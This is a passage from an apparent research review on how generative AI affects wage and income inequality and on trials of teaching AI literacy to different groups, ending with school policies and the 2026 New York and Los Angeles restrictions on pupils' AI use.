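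These figures only illustrate the logic, because they combine an experiment on a single email in Argentina with data on American households. With these gains, the gap narrows only if the adoption rate among less educated people is more than 67% of the rate among graduates (0.834 divided by 1.242). In the Census figures, the ratio is 59%. If 48% of people without college had used AI instead of 42%, the gap would have shrunk slightly.

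The same calculation gives different answers for private life and for work, using the figures from the Brookings survey.

| Adoption figures | Less educated | More educated | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 0% | 0.548 |
| Census, anyone in the household | 41.9% | 70.6% | 0.616 |
| Brookings, personal use | 46% | 67% | 0.535 |
| Brookings, use at work | 12% | 33% | 0.674 |
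| Everyone uses AI | 100% | 100% | 0.140 |

Use at work probably matters most for pay, and it is also where the gap widens most. But the calculation assumes that people who don't use AI now would gain as much as the people in the experiment, which is doubtful for workers such as roofers, who have few emails to answer. The gains are also uncertain. If less educated people's extra gain were at the top of the experiment's margin of error, the threshold would be 56% instead of 67%, and the gap would narrow even using the Census figures.

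### Between access and benefit

Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, uses the term "adoption margin" for everything between having access to AI and getting value from it, including whether people use the tool, which tasks they choose, how they work with it and what help their employer gives. Experimenters usually decide these things themselves, so Imas thinks experiments measure AI's potential productivity and most workplaces realize less of it.

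Buying AI tools may not lead to wide use or higher output. In a study Imas describes, Chen and Stratton followed 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding tools. Eighteen months later, only about half of the engineers had started using them. Coding activity rose by 8.5%, but total output did not clearly rise, except at firms whose main product is software. A bank that maintains its own trading platform, for example, may have no use for more code.

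Imas sees two possible futures. In "catch-up", cheaper tools and better training lead the people who gained most in experiments to start using AI, and inequality falls. In "lock-in", early adopters build up skill and reorganize their work around AI, so both their lead in adoption and their gain per user grow. Employers may influence which of these happens. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those without such support. Only a quarter of front-line staff had that support. Imas warns that supportive leaders may be more common in firms where staff would have used AI anyway.

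### What a fixed task leaves out

Higher adoption would not be enough to make incomes more equal if AI also changed who has a job. Lichtinger and his co-author Seyed Hosseini point out that experiments that give everyone the same task miss differences within occupations as well as between them, because junior and senior staff do different work. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner looks after clients. If both draft a memo in an experiment, the associate may gain more from AI, but AI may also leave the firm with fewer memos for associates to write.

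A randomized trial also can't record a firm's decision not to hire. If an AI assistant makes a team of twelve support agents a third faster, nine of them can handle the same number of customers. The nine may be more equal in performance than the twelve were, but the effect on inequality depends mostly on whether the other three keep their jobs. They might, if cheaper support leads the company to offer more of it.

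Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern. But firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways, such as having already planned to hire fewer beginners. Junior workers are also not necessarily less educated. A junior analyst usually has a degree, so a loss of such jobs would hurt young graduates most and could even narrow the pay gap between education groups.

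### Models of AI and wages

Economists have long described wages as a race between technology, which raises demand for educated workers, and schools, which supply them. If demand grows faster than supply, graduates' pay rises relative to other workers' pay. This theory of skill-biased technological change fitted the early computer age well, but it did not explain why low-paid jobs also grew while jobs in the middle declined. According to a later theory, routine-biased change, computers replaced routine work, such as bookkeeping and operating machines, which was common in the middle of the pay scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to a fall in the relative wages of workers who specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

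Generative AI can also do non-routine work, which makes a different outcome possible. David Autor argued in 2024 that AI could let more people make some of the high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, programmers and educators. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) gives the example of a nurse practitioner who uses AI guidance to do parts of a diagnosis that once required a physician. More people could then compete for well-paid work, which would lower its pay. Autor's claim is about people who already have related knowledge, so it applies more to the nurse practitioner than to someone with no medical training.

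Daron Acemoglu is more doubtful. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he argued that AI could increase inequality even if it made low-skilled workers more productive at some tasks, unless it also created new tasks for them. If call-centre workers can each handle twice as many calls but customers don't call more often, the company needs fewer workers, and those it lets go have to compete for other low-paid jobs. Acemoglu expected AI to raise inequality less than earlier automation did, but found no evidence that it would reduce wage inequality. He also assumed that AI would take on only a small share of tasks within ten years, an estimate that now looks too low.

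Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, are more optimistic. In their model of the US labour market, AI can automate a task, make everyone faster at it, or simplify it so that it takes less skill. They used data on Americans' careers to estimate how skills affect pay, and had language models rate what AI could do to each task. In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%, mainly because of simplification.

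Those results assume that everyone adopts AI. Althoff and Reichardt then added the cost of training and reorganization, estimated from data on who used AI at work in 2024. This cost was 28% of output for workers in the lowest quarter of learning ability and 22% for those in the highest. The wage ratio still fell, by 15%, but the average wage gain shrank from 28% to 0.3%. With average pay almost flat, a narrower gap means some people's wages fall. These costs may decline as AI becomes easier to use, so the estimate that includes them could be too pessimistic for the long run. The model also leaves out unemployment.

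Hosseini and Lichtinger reach the opposite conclusion, that AI on balance increases inequality between occupations. In their model, AI raises pay in occupations where it makes workers more productive and lowers it where it lets more people qualify. Productivity rises most in occupations that need a lot of expertise, which widens pay gaps. Lower entry barriers narrow them, partly because some workers leave low-paid jobs and employers have to pay more to replace them. But few people come close to qualifying for the highest-paid jobs even with AI's help, so the highest earners face little new competition. A longer-run version of the model suggests that lower barriers alone would reduce inequality between occupations by about 9%, but that 80% of this reduction would take nine years to happen because people have to retrain.

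The two models differ partly because Althoff and Reichardt let AI help weaker workers catch up within an occupation, as happened in several experiments, while Hosseini and Lichtinger study only gaps between occupations. Both rely on language models' ratings of how AI will change thousands of tasks, which nobody can fully check in advance. Together, they are better evidence that the outcome is uncertain than that either model's prediction is right.

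### Why better AI could narrow a gap and then widen it

The reversal that Benzell and Myers describe is clearest when the parts of a job depend on each other instead of adding up. Suppose a job combines analysis with client meetings, and output is the square root of the product of a worker's two skill scores. Being bad at one part then reduces the value of being good at the other. The stronger worker scores 4 for analysis and 9 for meetings, and the weaker one scores 1 and 4. AI can do the analysis, and each worker uses it only if it is better at analysis than they are.

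| AI's score for analysis | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

At first AI helps only the weaker worker. Once it is better at analysis than both workers, they both use it, and the remaining difference in output comes from their skill in client meetings. Better analysis makes that skill worth more, so the difference grows again. But the ratio between their outputs does not grow, and in this example the weaker worker ends up much closer to the stronger one in relative terms than without AI, even when the absolute difference is larger.

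If the weaker worker were the better analyst, AI would help the stronger worker first and the gap would widen from the start. Among 1,618 American workers, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between maths and verbal scores on a college admission test, so AI that does mathematical or verbal work will often help the weaker worker first. Other researchers have estimated negative correlations for social and manual skills, from about −0.4 to −0.6.

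Pay also depends on how many people do the same tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, link wage inequality to workers crowding into a narrow set of tasks. In their model, too, better AI tools can raise or lower inequality.

In an early translation experiment, better AI still helped slower workers more than faster ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time translators needed by 21% for the slower half and 5% for the faster half. That would narrow differences in earnings if there were enough work for everyone, but translation is also where freelancers are most exposed to AI.

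### Who gets hired for freelance work

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 2.26 million contracts completed by 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to early 2026 on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs. They rated each kind of work's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that someone could do in half the time or less with a language model. Photography scored 0.02 and legal translation 0.80. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts fell by about 7% in the most exposed work, relative to work with no exposure.

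Siddiq and Zhang then estimated how well different parts of a freelancer's profile predicted demand. In the work most exposed to AI, the contribution of self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. They interpret this as commoditization. If AI makes everyone's translations similar, clients have less reason to pay for a better translator and more reason to choose a cheaper one.

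The 7.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A translator's profile shows their occupation, so a general fall in demand for translation would lower the profile's predicted value even if clients still compared translators in the same way. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows mechanically from the fall in demand.

Freelancers with strong profiles used to get more work than others. Nielsen, in *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity*, reports that this advantage shrank by 6.2% in the most exposed work, and by 10.3% in the final year. UCLA Anderson Review reports that freelancers who charged less had gained 7.9% in contracts by the end of the period. It adds that Siddiq and Zhang can't fully separate a change in how clients judge freelancers from a change in the jobs those clients post.

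Translators without degrees now have a better chance against those with degrees, but demand has weakened and price matters more. This levelling may therefore benefit only clients. The study measured contracts rather than earnings, and it missed freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, some of whom may have lost the most.

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, compared freelance postings that involved AI with others in the same kind of work and month. The AI postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher. They also included slightly more tasks on average, so the larger budgets may reflect larger projects rather than higher rates. Meanwhile, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Many of the AI projects involve video or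 software, so writers who lost work would have to learn to do those projects to benefit from them.

### Whether AI skills raise pay

Some published wage premiums for AI skills are large, such as the 62% estimate from the accounting firm PwC that Smith (2026) reports. Raw premiums have a selection problem, because people with AI skills often already had other valuable skills. Upwork found that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40% more per hour, but one of its managers said the premium typically went to people with experience in the field, such as machine learning experts, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). The same problem made the wage premium for computer users in the 1980s hard to interpret.

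A closer comparison gives a much smaller number. In *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) analysed more than 53 million US job postings, comparing those from the same year, occupation, industry, firm and county and accounting for how many skills each one listed. Postings that asked for at least one newly emerging skill offered 2 to 4% more, or $1,000 to $2,000 on a $50,000 salary. The new skills included many besides AI, and the better-paid postings may have been for more senior people, so the figure doesn't show how much an AI course would raise someone's pay.

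Hiring experiments address selection by changing only what a CV says about AI. Fabian Stephany and colleagues showed 1,700 recruiters in the United States and Britain pairs of otherwise identical candidates. Those with AI skills were 8 to 15% more likely to get an interview, and the skills partly made up for being older or having less education, according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026). But these recruiters were not filling real jobs. Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 CVs to real British vacancies, and the title of their paper, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, suggests that any benefit was hard to find.

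British survey data suggest that less qualified workers may benefit most from AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Employee Pay in the United Kingdom* (2025), Schulz, Valizade and colleagues surveyed 5,460 employees in mid-2023 about their pay and how often they used AI software or automated machines such as robots. People who used these technologies more often earned more, and the link was strongest among lower-skilled workers who used them frequently. Less qualified workers also did better where employers gave staff a say in pay, which only about a third do, according to Schulz, Valizade and colleagues' *Can AI help close the UK pay gap?* (2025).

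The survey can't show that AI raised anyone's pay. A factory technician who works with robots probably earned more than a cleaner before the robots arrived. Schulz and colleagues also had no data from each respondent's own employer, so they used averages for firms of similar size in the same industry and region. The Danish study is stronger evidence because it followed the same workers' earnings over time. It found no measurable effect of chatbots.

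Even if AI skills help one worker earn more than a colleague, pay across the occupation can stagnate. Smith describes an analysis of 321 US occupations by the investment firm Apollo, which found that real wage growth after 2023 was about 6.7% slower in jobs where people use AI. The number of those jobs did not measurably fall.

Graduates hold many of these jobs, and their lead in pay has started to shrink. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that the US college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. On the logarithmic scale that economists normally use, graduates went from earning about 87% more than other workers to about 78% more. Wage growth slowed most in occupations highly exposed to AI. The timing fits a fall in demand for graduates caused by AI, but higher interest rates and a hiring slump in technology firms came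 in the same years. If AI is responsible, it is narrowing the pay gap by holding graduates back rather than by helping other workers catch up.

### Income from capital

Wages are only part of income. If AI replaces work, some of the money firms spent on salaries goes to the owners of the firms and the technology. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), modelled this for Britain. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. But high earners also owned the most wealth and kept more of it in shares, so they benefit when returns on capital rise.

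The economists measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything. In their main scenario, AI takes over tasks on about the same scale as earlier automation. High earners' wages fall and the Gini coefficient for wages drops by 1.73 points, but the coefficient for wealth rises by 7.18 points. In the same model, earlier automation raised the wage coefficient by 2.05 points and the wealth coefficient by 6.89 points. If AI makes high earners more productive instead of just replacing their work, wage inequality falls less, or not at all.

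AI literacy has little influence on who gains from higher returns on capital. A warehouse worker who learns to use a chatbot well but owns no shares gets none of the extra return. Rockall and colleagues also modelled a 15% tax on capital, which lowered the wealth coefficient by 3.7 points but reduced output by 26.9%, because firms adopted less AI.

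## Trials of teaching people to use AI

An AI course can change what people know, how they use AI, the quality of their work, or later outcomes such as whether they find a job. An improvement in one of these is weak evidence of an improvement in the next. For example, someone may learn to write good prompts but have a job with no use for them. A course could also help everyone who takes it and still widen inequality, if less advantaged people gain less from it or never enrol.

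The experiments that compared people working with and without AI can't show what teaching adds. In the Argentine experiment, for instance, everyone who got the assistant also got the tutorial. Anand and Idan recommend short training based on a link between students' skill with AI and their gains, but that link doesn't show that a course would have the same effect. To measure the effect of a lesson, researchers have to give two randomly assigned groups the same tool and teach only one of them.

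### Short online lessons

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a game about how chatbots work makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. They recruited 313 American adults through Prolific and analysed the results of 274. About half played the game, which casts the player as a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a sentence, imitate sample answers to questions, and pick the better of two acceptable answers. The game also includes short explanations of made-up facts, stereotypes and persuasion techniques. The rest watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

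Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting "featured" options. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If someone had an even chance of agreeing without the game, playing it would lower that chance to 37%, with a margin of error from about 25% to almost 50%.

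This is stronger evidence than exists for most short lessons, because the researchers recorded what people did. It is less clear that players became better at telling good requests from bad ones, since the charity's chatbot also persuaded fewer of them. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity more than video viewers did ($72 against $63 on average) and gave the fraudulent chatbot less ($43 against $61). This may reflect better judgement, but the fraudulent chatbot persuaded far fewer people than the charity's did, so its averages come from small groups. Payments this large from people earning $12 an hour for the study also suggest that they were not spending their own money.

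Fan and colleagues also report that the game improved AI literacy. On a scale from 10 to 70, players rated their own literacy at 55.2 on average and video viewers rated theirs at 51.4, a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. Self-ratings are weak evidence that players had learned anything. The researchers used education only as a control when they analysed persuasion. Education had no clear relation to who was persuaded, but that doesn't show whether less educated players benefited from the game as much as others did.

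In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested 605 American adults using both multiple-choice questions and self-ratings. Participants used an interactive tutorial, read a plain text version of it, or had no lesson. Google developed the interactive tutorials, which let people change something and see the result, such as how an AI sorts images when the categories in its training data change. The multiple-choice questions described real incidents, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower, and participants chose what the problem was and what might reduce it.

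| Topic | Group | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How categories shape a dataset | Interactive tutorial | 53% | 67% | 14 |
| | No lesson | 46% | 58% | 12 |
| Diversity | Interactive tutorial | 69% | 81% | 12 |
| | No lesson | 63% | 71% | 8 |

People who had no lesson improved almost as much as people who used the tutorial. They may have got used to the questions, or the second set may have been easier. After adjusting for starting scores, the group without a lesson scored about 4 points lower than the interactive group across all four topics, and the text group scored about 1 point lower than the interactive group. Both differences could be due to chance.

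Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the simulations improve AI literacy. They rely mainly on the rise in scores within the interactive group, which is a mistake because scores could have risen without the simulations. The tutorials may still have helped, since the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 10 points over no lesson. Scores on language models, the topic closest to everyday use of generative AI, fell on some measures in all three groups. The participants were well educated, with a bachelor's degree the most common qualification.

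Results for students conflict too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 study, co-written by Aru, in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Both could be right, because a lesson may persuade people to question an answer without giving them the subject knowledge they usually need to see what is wrong with it.

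### Whether longer courses change what people do

The US Navy trainees who took Bogart's test of AI literacy were in a six-week robotics course that included six modules on using AI, with lectures, discussions and practice in a simulated environment. Bogart and colleagues found that trainees improved on the course's own quizzes and applied tasks, but their scores on a general AI literacy test did not rise.

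Bogart and colleagues think general tests cover abstract ideas too much and practical work too little. That is plausible, because a trainee can learn to label images consistently without getting better at defining machine learning. But trainees took the same quiz before and after each module, so some of their improvement may have come from remembering the questions. Each of the two rounds had only 13 trainees, too few to detect anything but a large change on the general test. The study also had no comparison group of similar trainees who took the rest of the training without the AI modules.

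A course for university staff shows more clearly what people do with such training. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 educators who took an online course designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks. It covered what AI can and can't do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers. Participants had to build a chatbot for their own work by writing its instructions in ordinary language. The researchers collected the 214 chatbots that participants built and more than 17,000 messages from conversations with those chatbots over a year and a half.

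The educators mostly used the techniques built into the course's template. Between 87% and 90% of their instructions gave the chatbot a role, some background or a series of steps, which were all in the template. The course also taught people to include worked examples and to tell the chatbot to reason step by step, but the template had no place for either. Examples appeared in 31% of the instructions, and requests for step-by-step reasoning in 2%. Leaving out those requests may do little harm, because newer models often reason this way without being told. In 13% of cases, the educators left blanks in the template.

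They were also better at describing what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Xiao and colleagues excluded chatbots with an unedited template and found that every remaining set of instructions named a task for the chatbot, but only 9.6% mentioned that it might make things up and 1.6% mentioned confidentiality. Builders repeatedly tested and revised the instructions for just 14% of the chatbots. Testing missed 74% of later adversarial use, in which people tried to make a chatbot do something it shouldn't.

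Still, 36 of the chatbots reached students, staff or other users outside the course, so some of the educators had put their training into practice. The study had no comparison group, and it included only the 87 educators who built at least one chatbot, so anyone who gave up earlier is missing. If highly educated people who finish the main assignment mostly use what a template gives them, a course for beginners probably needs good templates even more. For example, a template for letters to a landlord could include a blank for the tenant's city and a reminder to ask for the relevant law.

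### Telling workers what ChatGPT can do

*The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) tested the simpler idea of telling workers how much time ChatGPT could save them. Between November 2023 and January 2024, about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations said whether ChatGPT could halve the time needed for six typical tasks in their job. A randomly chosen group then saw experts' answers beside their own, with a sentence or two of explanation for each task. The rest saw only a summary of their own answers.

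The gap between workers' beliefs and the experts' assessments shrank by 15%, and the change was still present in a follow-up survey two weeks later. But workers who had seen the experts' answers were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks.

Information may still matter, because the change in beliefs was fairly small. On average, a worker who had rated ChatGPT's potential 20 percentage points lower than the experts did would have ended up 17 points lower. The response rates imply that about 6,000 people completed the follow-up, so the researchers could have missed an increase in use of one or two points. Two weeks may also be too short for someone to try a new tool, particularly if they need permission.

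Information alone would probably do little, however. In the published version, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, even people who had used ChatGPT before and thought it could halve the time for a task planned to use it for that task in only 36% of cases. Among workers who saw large time savings but didn't plan to use it, the most common reasons were a need for training (42%) and employer restrictions (36%). Fewer than 9% feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology.

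People who had already used ChatGPT were 28% less likely to say they needed training, so some of the stated need may be reluctance to try something unfamiliar. Women responded more strongly to the information than men did, but 45% of the women who saw large savings and didn't plan to use ChatGPT said they needed training first. A course might help them more than another description of the benefits, but training workers doesn't remove employers' restrictions. The experiment also dates from an early period, when ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5 and few Danish employers encouraged its use.

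### Adults with less education

Few completed randomized trials have taught AI skills to the people who use AI least, such as adults with little schooling or people looking for work. One exception is *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, a trial with Australian adults who had no university education but had used ChatGPT. It tested two brief lessons, developed with members of the public, on thinking critically about which health questions to ask a chatbot. Asking what a medical term means is usually less risky than asking whether chest pain can wait until Monday. Because the trial included only people without a university education, it can show whether the lessons work for them but not whether graduates would have learned more.

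Evidence from basic computer courses is encouraging but indirect. *Assessing the Employment Impacts of Digital Upskilling for Low-Tech Adults* (Zuo and Jackson, 2025) is a pilot study of whether such training affects employment. In the course it studied, Byte Back, a nonprofit in Washington and Baltimore, gave disadvantaged adults 24 hours of hands-on computer teaching. Most learners were young, Black and long-term unemployed.

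RAND's *This Digital Skills Training Tripled Job Rates. Why Didn't It Survive?* (2025) bases its headline on almost 300 participants. A job rate can triple and still be low if few people had jobs at the start. For example, if it rose from one in twenty learners to three in twenty, most would still be unemployed. People who enrol in a course to find work are also usually looking for it already, and some would have found it without the course. Measuring the course's effect would require following similar people who wanted a place and didn't get one.

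Byte Back's learners also needed to learn to use a computer, so the result may not apply to a lesson on chatbots. But it does suggest that a local organisation can recruit people whom an online panel tends to miss. RAND estimates that up to one third of American workers lack fundamental digital skills, including many young people who use phones all day.

### Trials under way

Several larger trials could fill some of these gaps. *Using Generative AI Well* (Brenøe and Thieme, 2026) describes the one most likely to show whether a lesson has lasting effects on pupils' lives. The trial, in Switzerland, is planned to include about 2,200 pupils at 74 schools who are near or just past the end of compulsory schooling. All of them receive ordinary training in applying for apprenticeships, and half of the schools, chosen at random, first get a 90-minute workshop on generative AI. Volunteers will rate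 the pupils' CVs, letters and practice interviews, and the researchers will use education registries to follow the pupils until December 2028.

Comparing letters with interviews will be useful because pupils can have a chatbot write their letters but have to answer an interviewer's questions alone. If only the letters improve, the workshop may have taught pupils to use the tool without making them better candidates.

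The most important outcome is whether pupils have a confirmed place in further education or an apprenticeship. The researchers assume that 80% would have one without the workshop, and calculate that they can reliably detect an increase of 6.2 percentage points. For an increase that large, almost a third of the pupils who would otherwise miss out would have to get a place because of the workshop, which is a lot to expect from 90 minutes. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected. If apprenticeships are scarce, a pupil with a better letter may also take a place from someone at another school.

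*Generative AI, Digital Skills, and Mental Wellbeing* (Li and McDonough, 2025) describes an ongoing trial with about 500 disadvantaged learners in Massachusetts. Everyone takes a course on word processing, email, online security and other basic skills, and about 220 also take a module on AI. The trial measures learning, life satisfaction and anxiety, so it could show whether teaching people about AI helps them learn other digital skills or just makes them more anxious. It won't show whether they find better jobs.

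The Massachusetts researchers assign whole classes, 45 in all, and classmates' results tend to be similar. If they are as similar as the Swiss team assumes for its schools, the Massachusetts trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Learners with the AI module also get more teaching overall, and the extra teaching could itself explain a benefit. The trial was due to end in May 2026.

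*AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) is a trial that invited half of about 900 Chilean business owners to a free online course. The course teaches marketing, stock management, record-keeping and financial planning through examples of AI prompts. Combining business knowledge with AI skills is sensible given the Kenyan experiment, in which struggling owners got reasonable advice but acted on the wrong parts of it. The team planned to measure prompting skill, business practices, revenue and profits for six months, so the trial could show whether better skills raise owners' incomes.

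Low take-up is the main danger, and Balmaceda and Ronconi expect it may happen. If a quarter of the invited owners took the course and their profits rose by 8%, average profits across everyone invited would rise by only 2%, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the profits of 900 small businesses.

Two other trials focus on adoption at work. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to four equal groups. One will get short training sessions, one will get emails that encourage AI use and suggest tasks, one will get both, and one will get neither. With 2,500 people per group, the trial can test whether the emails work as well as training and whether either still has an effect weeks later. It will also look separately at employees who have access to AI but haven't made it part of their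 work.

The bank trial's main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools, which doesn't measure whether their work improves. Training might lower the count if people learn to ask for what they want in one clear message instead of five. The research team includes staff of OpenAI, which benefits from heavier use. The trial was due to finish on 31 October 2026.

Giuntella and colleagues (2026), in *Making Workers AI Ready*, address the question the Danish experiment left open. They plan to give about 3,000 American workers a writing or coding task and let them decide whether to use AI. One group will read that AI can raise productivity, another that they are free to use it without any effect on their pay, a third both messages, and a fourth neither. If permission raises use and information doesn't, that would support the Danish workers' explanation that rules hold them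 back. However, relying on a researcher's permission is much less risky than relying on a manager's, so the effect could be smaller in a real job.

### Who gets the training

Training, like AI itself, can widen a gap if better-off people are more likely to take it up. Suppose training raises the share of people who use AI well by 20 percentage points among those who take it. If 24% of graduates and 10% of other workers take it, the share rises by 4.8 points among all graduates and by 2 points among all other workers.

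Even a free online course can help only people who hear about it, expect it to be useful, and have a suitable device and some free time. In *(404) Job Not Found*, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) report that many disadvantaged workers want to learn about AI but can't keep up with a course on top of what they have to do to get by. Trials that pay volunteers to take a lesson avoid this obstacle, so they probably overstate how much an optional course would help people with little spare time.

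Employer training could solve the problem of time, but it goes mostly to people who already have an advantage. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used a national survey from November 2025. About 38% of employed people said AI training was important to them, but only 15.9% said their employer offered any. Workers without a college degree were among those with the least access, and only 22.9% of them had used AI at work in the past year, compared with 58.7% of graduates.

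The economists asked workers without access what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. They asked workers who had access how big a raise they would need to take an identical job without it.

| | Workers without access: pay cut they would accept | Workers with access: raise they would need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% of workers | 26% of workers |
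| Up to 10% of salary | 20% | 21% |
| More than 10% of salary | 19% | 53% |
| Average | 11.4% of salary | 24.2% of salary |
| Median | 0 | 15% of salary |

Most workers without access would give up no pay, so the 11.4% average comes from a minority who gave large figures. On a $50,000 salary, 11.4% is $5,700 a year, far more than the $1,000 to $2,000 that job postings add for new skills of all kinds. The pay cut was hypothetical, so some people may have named a figure they would not accept in practice.

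People with access to training gave much higher figures, but some may never have taken a course, so the figures don't necessarily show that training was valuable. Liberty Street Economics suggests the figures could be higher because people demand more to give up a benefit than they would pay to get it, and because employers may offer training where AI is most useful.

Workers without a college degree were willing to give up a larger share of their pay for access to training than graduates were. This is evidence against the idea that workers without degrees get less training because they don't want it. But they tend to earn less, so the difference in dollars may be smaller or absent. For example, 5% of a $40,000 salary and 2.5% of an $80,000 salary are both $2,000.

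Many people have a practical reason not to want training. Among workers who didn't consider training important, 48.5% said they didn't expect to use AI in their job. A roofer who says this may be right, and a course would then have to be useful outside work or lead to a different job. Oduro and Akanegbu warn that changing jobs this way often goes badly, and that people who take AI courses to enter a new field may find only short-term, badly paid and insecure work. A trial that measured only whether people were employed would count these cases as successes.

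## Policy options for teaching AI literacy to underserved groups

People who get little out of generative AI may lack a teacher, spare time, a computer, an employer who lets them use AI, or a chatbot that handles their language well. Each problem needs a different policy. A free online course, for example, won't help a warehouse worker who has no free evenings or a farmer whose chatbot misunderstands the local language. Governments have worked through schools, adult courses, employers, subsidies and local organisations, but each misses some of the people who most need help.

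### Schools

Schools can teach children whose parents would not think to sign them up for a course. But many teachers have had to decide for themselves what to teach about AI. In June 2026, the OECD and the European Commission published a school framework that gives them a shared starting point. According to the European Commission, it has 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. It also describes what pupils should be able to do at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The OECD and European Union team designed it to fit into existing subjects, and some of its activities teach AI concepts offline, which suits schools with few computers.

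A framework doesn't provide money or trained teachers, so well-staffed schools may be the first to use it. Governments can train teachers in large numbers. The World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia* reports that Türkiye has trained over 157,000 educators through a central network, and that Romania has retrained nearly 83,000 teachers, almost half its teaching workforce, in digital teaching. The report also finds that training in AI is uneven and often theoretical, so these totals are weak evidence of what pupils learn.

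*Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), a US executive order signed by President Trump in April 2025, created a White House task force and a national AI competition, and called for partnerships with AI companies to produce online teaching materials. It specifies no new funding, but directs agencies to favour AI when they award existing grants, including grants for teacher training, and to seek contributions from industry.

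If the grants don't grow, money for AI training has to come from something else, possibly the reading and maths lessons that pupils need to judge a chatbot's answers. The order also sets no target for low-income pupils, so districts with staff to write grant applications may benefit most. Its supporters could reasonably reply that free materials cost a poor district nothing and that redirecting grants is quicker than passing a new law, but a school still needs a teacher with time to use the materials.

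### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. New York City's moratorium runs from its programme for two-year-olds to 8th grade, when most pupils are 13. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the district's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles blocked generative AI for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils, but only on district devices, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Both districts had banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and were moving away from those bans by August 2023.

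Older pupils in New York can still use some AI. Up to 50,000 high school students will try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, for no more than 45 minutes a week. Every high school student must take two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is, its biases and risks, and its effects on careers. The city makes exceptions for some pupils with disabilities, for multilingual learners and for career programmes such as computer science. In Los Angeles, pupils aged 13 or over could previously use approved tools after completing lessons on responsible use, according to K-12 Dive.

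Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity, makes the main objection to restricting students' use of AI. He argues that children from middle- and upper-income families will learn to use AI anyway, while New York's poor children will "be the ones who will suffer" (quoted in Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

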